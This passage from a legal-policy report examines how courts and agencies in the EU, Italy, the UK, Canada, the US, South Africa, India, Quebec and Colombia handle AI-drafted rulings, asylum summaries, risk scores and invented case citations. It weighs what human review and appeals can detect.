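The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate data protection bill, part of the same November 2025 package. One change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the bill moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, made the same criticism.

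National governments appear to have dropped most of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22 from the Council's first compromise text. A German lobbying letter from April, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the second compromise was practically the same as the current rule. The two were on opposite sides, so their agreement about the drafts is good evidence. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to national delegations, listed the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning automated decisions.

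The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes changes to several parts of the GDPR but none to Article 22. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February, and the Parliament and the Council will then negotiate. Until they agree on a text, Article 22 remains as it was when the CJEU decided SCHUFA.

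Even if the Commission's contract rule returned, little would change for courts and agencies, because they do not decide appeals or benefit claims under contracts. They would still need a law that authorises automation and protects the people affected.

### Italy reserves the decision to the magistrate

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, contains a more direct rule. Under Article 15, when courts use AI, every decision about the following is always reserved to the magistrate:

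- interpreting and applying the law
- assessing facts and evidence
- adopting the ruling

In Italy, "magistrate" covers judges and public prosecutors. The law applies whether or not a system is high-risk, makes profiles or handles personal data.

The Italian rule is stricter than Virginia's because it refers to facts and evidence. A judge can satisfy Virginia's rule without opening the file. An Italian judge who signs a draft without opening the file has adopted the ruling but left the assessment of evidence to the software. The Italian rule comes close to the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in Morgan.

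Article 15 does not ban recommendations. It provides for AI use in courts, with the Ministry of Justice regulating tools that organise court services, simplify judicial work or handle related administration. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, testing and using AI in the ordinary courts also requires the ministry's authorisation. A judge may presumably read a proposed outcome, as long as they then assess the case. As in Morgan, it is unclear how much of the file the judge must read.

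The article sets no penalty for a breach. Unlike Hayes's first draft in Virginia, it also does not require a record of why the judge accepted or rejected a recommendation. Italian judges must give reasons for their rulings anyway, but those reasons do not have to mention the software.

### One recommended dismissal under all three rules

Suppose the woman's appeal comes before an Italian court in January 2028. The court installed its software the month before, so the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The software misses the consultant's letter and recommends dismissal. One judge might sign the draft without opening the file, while another might read the letter and then decide for herself.

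| Rule | Judge who signs the draft unread | Judge who reads the letter and decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probable breach, because the signature had no real influence on the result | No breach by this judge |
| AI Act | No breach through the signature alone; the provider or court may have failed in its own duties | The same duties apply to the provider and the court |
| Italy's Article 15 | Breach, because the judge did not assess the evidence | No breach, whether or not she agrees with the software |

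If a dismissal based on an unread draft counts as solely automated under the GDPR, the court needs a law that authorises it. The court could hardly claim that Italian law does so, because Article 15 of the Italian law reserves the decision to the magistrate.

The AI Act is more useful for finding out why the letter went missing. If the software did not report the unreadable page, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the software reported it but the court had not trained the judge to respond, the court may be at fault. If the provider and the court did everything correctly and the judge ignored the warning, the AI Act offers the woman little beyond an explanation.

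She would still have to prove that the judge did not open the file. A high-risk system must keep automatic logs, which might show that the judge accepted the draft within a minute but would not necessarily record whether the judge had read the paper file. Her simplest argument on appeal would probably be that the ruling gives no reason for disregarding her main evidence, which she could argue without knowing that the court had used software.

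SCHUFA would matter more if the recommendation came from outside the court. Suppose a national medical office used software to give each claimant a mobility score, and courts dismissed almost every appeal from claimants with low scores. The score could then be an automated decision based on health data, and the office would need a law authorising it. The woman could challenge the office directly and ask how it calculated her score. If she learned that it had relied on a single 60-metre walk, she would have a specific error to correct, perhaps before a judge saw the score.

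## Immigration cases: officials who decide from AI summaries and scores

In SCHUFA, the score counted as a decision because banks almost always followed it. In immigration cases, an official usually makes the decision, and the software may only summarise an interview, rearrange a file or rate a person's risk, without proposing an outcome. The official then works from the result. Officials can override a recommendation they disagree with, but they cannot correct an omission from a summary unless they know about it.

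### The Home Office's two tools

To get asylum in the UK, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country, for a reason such as religion or political opinion. A caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decides the claim by weighing what the applicant said in an interview against information about that country. The caseworker may not have conducted the interview.

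The Home Office has a tool for each of these sources. Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of the interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the Home Office's own notes on conditions in each country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital-rights group Open Rights Group, says that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also says that the search tool was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. But Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reprints a minister's answer to Parliament on 20 April that the summary tool was not yet in operational use. The rollout may have come in the last days of that month.

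Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum. But suppose a man says on page 34 of his transcript that the police arrested him again after he signed a petition, and the summary mentions only the first arrest. A caseworker who relies on the summary could reason independently and still wrongly conclude that the police had lost interest in him.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on 2024 pilots that compared caseworkers with and without an AI tool.

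| | Interview summaries | Country search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. These figures are uncertain because participants recorded their own times and the Home Office chose units that were available rather than representative.

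Technical specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The findings on time savings and decision quality therefore both come from caseworkers who used only summaries that had passed this check. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar share, but the evaluation does not report the shares or the sample size, so a modest effect on quality could have gone unnoticed.

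Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase of the summary pilot, and the Home Office discarded the second survey because just six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics of the tool often cite the 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, which is apparently six of the 26. Of the 39 people who answered about the search tool, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and two people (5%) were not.

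The evaluators also interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, none of whom thought it had influenced their decisions. Their answers are weak evidence for the same reason as the trial judge's assurance in Loomis. Some interviewees said the tool saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

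### Checks after the rollout

Home Office specialists no longer check every AI summary. Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers. If the sample of 203 was random, the first-stage failure rate across all summaries was probably between 16% and 28%.

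Open Rights Group compares this with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the tool has got worse, but the two figures measure different things. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary now fails if it is not useful for orientation in the case or scores two or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot fail it. In the pilot, summaries could be removed for missing information. The new test is therefore stricter in one respect and more lenient in another, and the man's summary might pass even though it left out his arrest.

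The group also says that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not published how many summaries it produced, so this figure is an estimate that assumes one for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the department handles in four months. Whatever the total, a sample of 203 is large enough to show that failures are common, but too small to show whether the tool fails more often for particular nationalities. The pilot was also too small to test this fully.

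Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months. If about one summary in five fails a specialist's check, caseworkers are either not noticing most of the faults or not reporting them. The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summaries, because specialists have stopped testing it, which a minister confirmed in August, according to EIN.

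### Can caseworkers save time and still read everything?

The government's main answer to its critics is that caseworkers still read the evidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister says caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the applicant before deciding. Quality checks also cover whether they considered every document. In October 2026 a spokesperson repeated that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

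*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, objects that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's statement, because a caseworker can read a summary and then a transcript without comparing them line by line. But a caseworker who reads the summary first may read the transcript mainly to confirm it.

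Illingworth raises a harder objection, arguing that the 23-minute saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, because the Home Office measured it while caseworkers were reviewing transcripts. This goes slightly too far, since a reader who knows the outline of a story can follow the details faster. The Home Office also designed the tool partly for caseworkers returning to a case they already know, who might use the summary instead of a second reading. Reading a 50-page transcript in 49 minutes is also possible, though fast, at about a minute a page.

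An average cannot show whether each caseworker did this. Some may have saved an hour by reading only the summary, while others read every page and saved no time. The Home Office might be able to tell from its case system's logs. Page references in the summary would also let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but they would not reveal the second arrest, because the summary left it out.

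An index of the transcript would be safer than a summary. It could list the pages where the applicant describes arrests, such as 12 and 34, and the caseworker would have to read those pages to learn what happened. An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues on reading legal complaints supports this idea, because highlighting saved time and summaries alone did not. An index can also miss a page, but it doesn't give the caseworker an account to rely on instead of the transcript.

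### The legal opinion of March 2026

Open Rights Group commissioned three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, to assess the tools. Their opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), is firmest on secrecy. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims or show them the summaries. The barristers think that fairness requires the department to do both and that the failure to inform applicants is "likely to be unlawful".

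Their other conclusions are more conditional. English law requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, known as the Tameside duty after a case from the 1970s. The barristers think the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not properly study the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the alternatives. A caseworker who relies on a summary that leaves out something relevant may also have failed to consider material evidence. Because a mistaken refusal can send someone back to torture, human rights law requires a rigorous assessment. The barristers think using AI can be compatible with this requirement, as long as there are suitable safeguards and the caseworker still makes the decision.

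Some later summaries make the opinion sound broader than it is. Alsherif and Deen write that it found the tools themselves likely to be unlawful. Open Rights Group says it found the Home Office's failure to follow the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI, likely to be unlawful. The barristers concluded that the Home Office had either not followed the Playbook or given serious cause for concern that it had not, but they thought it unlikely that the law directly required the department to follow the Playbook as a whole. The opinion is also advice to a campaigning client, not a court ruling.

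The Home Office, quoted in the opinion, says it does not tell applicants because the tool is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. A faulty summary does little harm if caseworkers always do this, and applicants then have less need to see it. But if caseworkers often don't review the full transcript, the applicant is the person best placed to notice the missing arrest. He already has access to the transcript and recording of his interview. Sending him the summary too would take little effort and would give the Home Office thousands of free checks a month. Some applicants would use their replies to reargue their claims, so the caseworker would need to separate those replies from corrections.

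### Does reading a summary count as "meaningful human involvement"?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's general rules on automated decisions. The new rules use the same test as those for law-enforcement bodies, "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including telling the person about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A campaigner at Open Rights Group therefore says the Act removed the right not to be subject to such decisions in most circumstances.

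Asylum claims are largely an exception. The Act keeps stricter limits for significant decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Most asylum claims depend on such data. If a refusal counted as solely automated, the Home Office would need explicit consent or a legal basis that met a test of substantial public interest. The meaning of "solely automated" therefore matters more to an asylum seeker than to someone refused credit by a shop.

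A caseworker who reads both the summary and the transcript is clearly involved. One who reads only the summary probably is too, at least under the Act, because the software hasn't suggested an outcome for her to approve. She has chosen the outcome herself and had full authority to choose another. The Act also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A plain summary of an interview doesn't score the applicant or predict his behaviour, so this factor doesn't help him.

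The applicant could argue that finding the facts is part of taking the decision. In an asylum claim, it may be the largest part, since the outcome often depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant and thinks he is in danger. If the caseworker never opened the transcript, the software in effect determined what the applicant had said. A court might accept this argument in an extreme case, but it would have to read the Act broadly. The phrase seems to fit officials who approve a machine's proposal without thinking better than those who think carefully about incomplete information.

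Ordinary asylum law gives the asylum seeker a stronger argument. Open Rights Group's barristers cite a Court of Appeal judgment, later endorsed by the House of Lords, that requires caseworkers to "take everything material into account". A second arrest is plainly material. He would only have to show that the caseworker failed to consider something important he said, not that AI was involved or that the caseworker's role was too small.

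### What asylum appeals can and cannot measure

When the Home Office refuses an application, the applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal judge. Published counts of waiting appeals differ. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* gives a record 104,400, while ECRE's *UK*, a bulletin from a European network of refugee organisations, gives more than 80,000 people at the end of 2025. Both report that the backlog almost doubled in a year.

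The number of successful appeals does not show how many mistakes the summary tool has made. The backlog is so large that many of the appeals judges now decide concern refusals from before April 2026. A tribunal may also allow an appeal because the applicant has brought new evidence or conditions in the country have worsened, in which case the caseworker may have made no mistake. Some mistakes also never reach a tribunal, because some applicants with a good case do not appeal and people granted asylum by mistake have no reason to.

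The rollout also removed the comparison group. If the Home Office had withheld summaries from a random share of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score, it could have compared how often appeals succeeded in each group. Reliably detecting a difference between a 40% success rate without the summaries and 42% with them would require roughly 9,500 decided appeals in each group. Comparing a few hundred summaries with their transcripts takes much less work and would measure the tool's errors, although it would not show how many of them affected a decision.

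According to Open Rights Group figures reported by EIN, the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Saving minutes on a transcript therefore need not shorten the wait for a decision. The figures don't establish that the tools slow caseworkers down, because staffing and the mix of claims may also have changed.

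The appeal may now also begin with an AI summary. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise evidence and list the disputed issues. They may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their judgments. They can also have Copilot check whether a draft ruling leaves any points unaddressed, which could bring the second arrest back to a judge's attention. But if the summary of the evidence omits the arrest again, the man will depend on his lawyer, if he has one, to mention it.

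### Canada: an officer decided, so the software did not matter

Canadian courts have dealt with a similar complaint since 2022. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused a work permit to Haghshenas, who wanted to run a business in Canada (Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions*). Haghshenas argued that the refusal came from artificial intelligence in Chinook, software that immigration officers use to view applications.

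Justice Brown of the Federal Court rejected this in 2023. He found that an officer had made the decision, although it had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" (quoted by BC Injury Law). He considered the use of AI "irrelevant" because a court reviewing the decision considers only whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance" (CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence*, a survey by Canadian immigration lawyers).

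The ruling is a weak precedent for AI, since Chinook may not contain any. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays stored information more conveniently and does not recommend decisions. HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair* argues that the fairness of relying on software depends on whether it is AI at all. It seems better to judge fairness by what the officer can see, because a spreadsheet that hides a letter can do as much damage as a language model that omits it, although only the language model can also invent a sentence.

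Later applicants have fared no better. One woman's challenge failed because her concerns about Chinook were speculation, not "clear evidence" (Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*). The court cited four rulings from 2023, including Haghshenas, for the view that using Chinook is not presumptively a problem. Yet applicants have few ways to get such evidence. In Mehrara (2024), the court considered how much they are entitled to know about the software, and the answer was "not much at all", in the words of Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In Ocran (2022), the Chinook spreadsheets were missing from the official record because the department had not kept them. The judge dismissed that case on other grounds and left the issue open, according to CILA.

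The Canadian approach still has the advantage that an applicant can win without proving anything about the software if the officer's reasons are flawed. The man with the second arrest would compare the refusal with his transcript and point out the gap. This works well when the officer explains the refusal in detail. If the reasons are two sentences long, the man may not be able to tell whether the officer judged the arrest unimportant or never saw it. Keeping the spreadsheet or summary in the court record would help show which happened.

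### The American detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases continue. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm and publish how it worked. They report that ICE detains more than 350,000 people a year.

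Under President Obama, the government stopped the tool from recommending that people be allowed to go free on bond. In June 2017, under President Trump, the government also stopped it from recommending release, even for people in the lowest risk group. *Disappearance of discretionary detention* reports that this left detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation. The law still required a separate decision for each person.

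*Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action in federal court in New York, challenged the result. The plaintiffs said that ICE's New York office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, and that the change to the tool was part of it. In 2020 the judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the policy while the case continued.

ICE's officers could still override the tool, so this arrangement would have satisfied a law like Virginia's, which only requires a human to be involved. But a recommendation that is the same for everyone contains no information about any individual. Suppose 40 of every 100 people arrested should go free. A tool that always recommends detention is wrong about all 40, and each will go free only if an officer overrides it. An officer who used to release low-risk people by agreeing with the tool now has to disagree with it to release them.

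The uniform change also made the policy easier to challenge in court. A Canadian applicant has to show how one officer handled one file, whereas the New York plaintiffs could point to a setting that affected everyone. An agency's own auditors could detect such a change without reading any files, by counting how often the tool recommends each outcome every month. After June 2017, they would have found no recommendations for release.

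## FJL v TGO in South Africa: a judgment that AI may have helped write

A father in Johannesburg appealed a judgment that relied on a nonexistent court case. He had better evidence than Canadian immigration applicants, who lost because they could not show what software had done to their files, but he also lost. The three appeal judges agreed that the order against him was correct, and only one of them discussed whether AI had helped to write the reasons for it.

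### A school dispute with an invented precedent

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, involved parents who had divorced in 2019. Their divorce order required the father to pay for their son and daughter to attend private schools. He stopped paying the fees in March 2025, and the school ended the children's enrolment that October. In November he asked the High Court to let him move them to a public school, where they would have had lessons in Afrikaans for the first time.

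An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, refused in December 2025 and ordered the parents to keep the children at the private school. The father asked for permission to appeal, which suspended the order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused permission and, at the mother's request, put the order back into force while the father applied to a higher court. All the disputed citations are in the March judgment.

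The father had an automatic right to an urgent appeal against enforcement of the order. Shortly before the hearing in May, his lawyers filed a list of 11 errors. A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the list, and the mother's lawyers accepted it. Justice Ingrid Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, set out the errors in a table with 12 rows. Two rows concern the same wrong reference, which may explain the different count.

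In eight of the twelve, the acting judge gave a wrong or conflicting reference for a real case. In three more, he cited a real case but some of the words he quoted came from elsewhere. The last was *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, a nonexistent case that he cited in five paragraphs.

A tired lawyer working by hand could mix up references to real cases, but tiredness less easily explains the reference to Lubbe. Opperman wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation, "certainly for the fictitious Lubbe reference". The judgment attributed some of the references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both sides agreed that the lawyer had never supplied them, so the court could not blame a lawyer for misleading the acting judge.

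### What the three judges decided

Justice Wright wrote for the majority, with Justice Mahosi agreeing. Wright held that the acting judge had been right to enforce the order, because a move in the middle of the school year would harm the children and the father was wealthy. He declined to discuss AI.

Lawyers for both parents had told the court that the acting judge's order was not a nullity (an act with no legal force). The father's side had a practical reason to concede this, because there could be no urgent appeal without an order to appeal against. A party who claims that no judge really decided the case can therefore undermine their own appeal.

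Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided by the application of law, in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. She reasoned that law must be something others can find and check, so non-existent cases and quotations assembled from several judgments are not law. A judgment must also reflect the judge's own considered view. If a machine really made the decision, she wrote, the judge has broken the oath of office and no court has heard the party.

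She did not apply this last step to the father's case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself and she thought it would be improper to ask him privately. The father's lawyer had argued that, whatever caused the errors, the acting judge had not properly considered the cases he cited, so the appeal court should decide the question again.

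Opperman did so using real authorities and reached the same result. She found that the father had created the emergency by letting the children's enrolment lapse, and that losing their school would do them lasting harm. Nobody disputed in the court papers that he could afford the fees, and he was boarding a business-class flight to Europe to watch rugby when he filed his urgent application.

The father eventually got a human decision based on real law, but the court ordered him to pay the mother's legal costs. Although he had been right about the citations, this did not change the outcome or the costs order.

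Opperman's views on section 34 are persuasive but not binding, because the other two judges did not join them. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the lawyer Dario Milo calls her judgment the leading discussion of the subject in the common law world. Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI hallucinations, but in October a Labour Court judge described FJL as a case in which that was found, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. The Labour Court judge also said that Opperman called for "zero tolerance", a phrase that comes from an Indian judgment she quoted.

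### The referral for a conduct inquiry

Opperman considered the errors a prima facie case of professional misconduct, meaning that the acting judge had a case to answer. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South Africa's lawyers, and stressed that her remarks were matters for the council to investigate, not findings.

It was not obvious which body should investigate. A newspaper article by Minenhle Nzimande, *Judges under AI scrutiny* (2026), reports that acting judges fall outside the disciplinary system for judges. Opperman's own account, however, is that the statute defines "judge" to include acting judges, and that the Judicial Conduct Committee has dealt with complaints against some of them. But an acting judge's term may end before the committee acts, and the constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. An acting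 judge remains a registered lawyer throughout, so the Council can investigate before, during or after the appointment.

Nzimande also answers the objection that a referral was excessive when the order was correct. Other courts read and rely on judgments, so an invented case can spread from one ruling to the next. Opperman adds that the breach is more serious when a judge commits it. If a lawyer cites a false case, the opposing lawyer can expose it before the court rules, but nobody checks a judge's citations until the ruling is issued, and by then a party has to appeal.

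### When courts set the ruling aside

The Supreme Court of India had taken a much stricter view of a similar problem four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's bank loans. The tribunal relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the other three were real judgments that did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The bank stated under oath that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

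The false precedents then spread in the way Nzimande fears. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its own ruling and upheld the first decision without noticing that the precedents were false.

The Supreme Court of India set aside both rulings. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result. Even an "iota" of such material is enough. The judges expressed no view on who should win. They sent the case back to the Mumbai tribunal and asked it to decide within two weeks if possible. By then almost two years had passed since the original order.

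Indian courts had not always been so strict. The Lokmat Times reports that in an earlier property case, a trial court had cited AI-generated decisions, and the Andhra Pradesh High Court gave a warning and decided the case on its merits. The Supreme Court took up the issue and said that relying on such judgments might be misconduct, not just a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

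The Indian rule is easy to apply, since a party only has to show that a precedent is false. It also gives judges a strong reason to check every citation. But it treats a ruling with one invented case among forty real ones the same as one that relies entirely on invented cases. If the South African judges had followed it, the order keeping the children in their school would have lapsed mid-year because of errors that did not change the outcome. A party who deserved to win would have to start again through no fault of their own.

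A court in Quebec took a position between these two. The case concerned an arbitral award, the decision of a private judge whom the parties choose and pay. In August 2025, the arbitrator decided a dispute between a clinic and a health authority in the health authority's favor (Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026)). The law firm Fasken explains that he dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute came too late under the contract.

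Three of the arbitrator's references led to unrelated judgments. Gluckstein's *An algorithm is not an arbitrator* notes that these were the only authorities in the arbitrator's own reasoning, and that all the others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) claims, less precisely, that AI had invented every citation in the award.

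In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Its reasoning resembles the rule against delegation. Parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide, and the court relied on the maxim that "he who decides must hear", as Sookman (2026) reports. The U.S. Supreme Court had used almost the same words in Morgan ninety years earlier. The Quebec court objected that the arbitrator had relied on invented authorities for the point that decided the case. Using AI was not in itself a ground for annulment, according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*.

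Parties to an arbitration normally cannot appeal, so the Quebec judge, unlike Opperman, could not decide the dispute again. That difference justifies different remedies. An appeal court that can examine the whole case should usually correct the reasoning itself, which is quicker. A court that can only uphold or annul a decision should annul it if the invented material supports a necessary step in the reasoning. Sending a case back to the same tribunal, as happened in India, makes sense only if someone there will do the work properly the second time.

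Arbitration also differs from court in that the parties can agree to give software a larger role. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 for small construction disputes. Software summarises the documents, the parties check the summary, the software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and completes it. The parties' check could catch a missing document before anyone relies on the summary. A benefit claimant, by contrast, cannot pick her tribunal or negotiate its procedure.

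### Colombia: a judge who showed his questions

In Colombia, a judge disclosed in his ruling that he had used AI. A mother had brought an urgent constitutional claim against her health insurer over charges for her autistic son's care, according to the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the health rights of autistic children and copied the questions and answers into his reasons. Mi Manizales del Alma (2024) published the Constitutional Court's bulletin on the case.

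The Court examined whether this had breached the right to due process, and in particular whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. It ruled that judges may use such tools if they do not delegate the core of their function. According to an official explainer published by Ámbito Jurídico (2024), the judge used ChatGPT to "extend" the arguments of the decision he had adopted.

That wording suggests that he decided first and then used the software to write more. Brazil's rules on drafts treat this as less risky than asking the software what the answer should be. The evidence for that order of events is still largely the judge's own description, much as the ruling in Loomis relied on the trial judge's assurance. But the ruling included his questions, so the higher court could see whether he had asked what the law says on children's treatment or who should win.

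The judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, then sent the ruling and the explainer to judicial staff nationwide in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

### What invented citations can prove

Opperman had only the text of the March judgment and the lawyers' checks of it, not the acting judge's drafts or any questions he might have asked a chatbot. Courts rarely publish such material, so an invented citation is often the only sign of AI use that a losing party can find.

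A faulty citation is good evidence that the judge did not look up the case, but weaker evidence about who made the decision. A judge could study the file, reach a conclusion and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases without checking them. In FJL the acting judge's main finding, that the father had engineered the crisis, depended on the facts of the case, and Opperman agreed with it. This is some reason to think that the acting judge had considered the evidence, although software can also summarise a file. There was stronger reason to infer that the arbitrator in Quebec had delegated the decision, because the arbitrator had no other authority for the point on which the claim failed.

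The absence of invented citations proves even less. The draft that wrongly rejected the woman's benefit appeal cited no false precedents, but it left out a letter, and searching a case-law database would not reveal that omission.

This kind of evidence will also become rarer as software improves. Suppose judges sign 1,000 AI drafts a year without reading them, and 3% of them contain an invented case. If the losing parties checked every citation, they could expose 30 of these rulings. If better software reduced the rate to 0.3%, they could expose only three, even though the judges would still have signed all 1,000 drafts unread. Fewer scandals over invented cases would therefore not show that judges were reviewing drafts more carefully.

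Other records sometimes reveal who did the work. Milo recalls assisting an arbitrator in 1999 and writing the first draft of the award. The losing company learned this from the arbitrator's itemised bill and tried to have the award set aside. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's help and the arbitrator had directed and revised the draft. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". An itemised bill would not show that a judge had used a chatbot, and most judges do not send bills.

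South Africa's Labour Court partly answered the problem of proof in a case called Molawa, in which three municipal employees challenged the chairperson of their disciplinary hearing. He had cited four authorities, but two did not exist and he had misstated a third. The court never established where the errors came from. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* explains why the judge thought this did not matter. If the chairperson had blindly relied on AI, his ruling could not stand. If he had made the errors himself and failed to explain them when the employees asked him to step down, that was prima facie evidence that he had not applied an independent mind to the law. The court halted the disciplinary hearing until another court could review his rulings.

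Under this approach, once a party shows that an authority is false, the decision-maker has to explain it. The party does not have to prove what happened on the decision-maker's computer. The approach works best for tribunals and disciplinary hearings, where the parties can ask for an explanation while the case is still open. A judge who has given a final judgment usually has no later occasion to explain.

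### What a party can do

Checking the judge's citations is one of the few tests that a losing party can carry out alone. The party finds each case in a law report or database, confirms that the reference matches the name, and looks for the quoted words. The father's lawyers strengthened their list by having the other side and a librarian confirm it before the hearing.

The next step is to connect the errors to the result, because an appeal court is likely to ask whether the order was right anyway, except in a system with a rule like India's. The woman with the benefit claim would do better to argue that the ruling ignores her consultant's letter than that a machine wrote the ruling. If she also found an invented case in it, she could use that to persuade the court to look at the evidence afresh, as the father's lawyer did.

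A false citation can also enter a ruling when a judge trusts a party's draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, the husband's lawyers included two invented cases in their submissions, and the trial judge issued an order that relied on fake cases. The state's Court of Appeals intervened, according to the law firm Werksmans. A party who receives a proposed order from the other side should check it before the judge signs it, because an objection at that stage costs less than an appeal.

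Suing the judge for damages is unlikely to work, at least in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had handed her entire decision to AI. He argued that such a ruling was not the act of a judge, so she should lose the immunity that protects American judges from lawsuits. *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the claim. Navarro reasoned that issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work, so immunity applied even if the allegation was true. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it.

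The Australian judges in the Pintarich majority asked whether the official had gone through a mental process of deciding, while Navarro asked what kind of act was at issue. Her approach makes sense because otherwise anyone who lost a case could sue the judge by alleging that AI had written the ruling. The man could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint.

A complaint may be the best way to find out what happened, because a disciplinary body can ask the judge to explain and an appeal court generally does not. But a finding of misconduct does not by itself change the ruling. A party who wants a different outcome needs to appeal in time rather than wait for the inquiry to finish.

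| Case | What the court knew | Effect on the ruling | Effect on its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| FJL, South Africa | Twelve citation errors, including one invented case; no finding on AI | Order upheld; one judge decided the question afresh | Referral to the lawyers' regulator |
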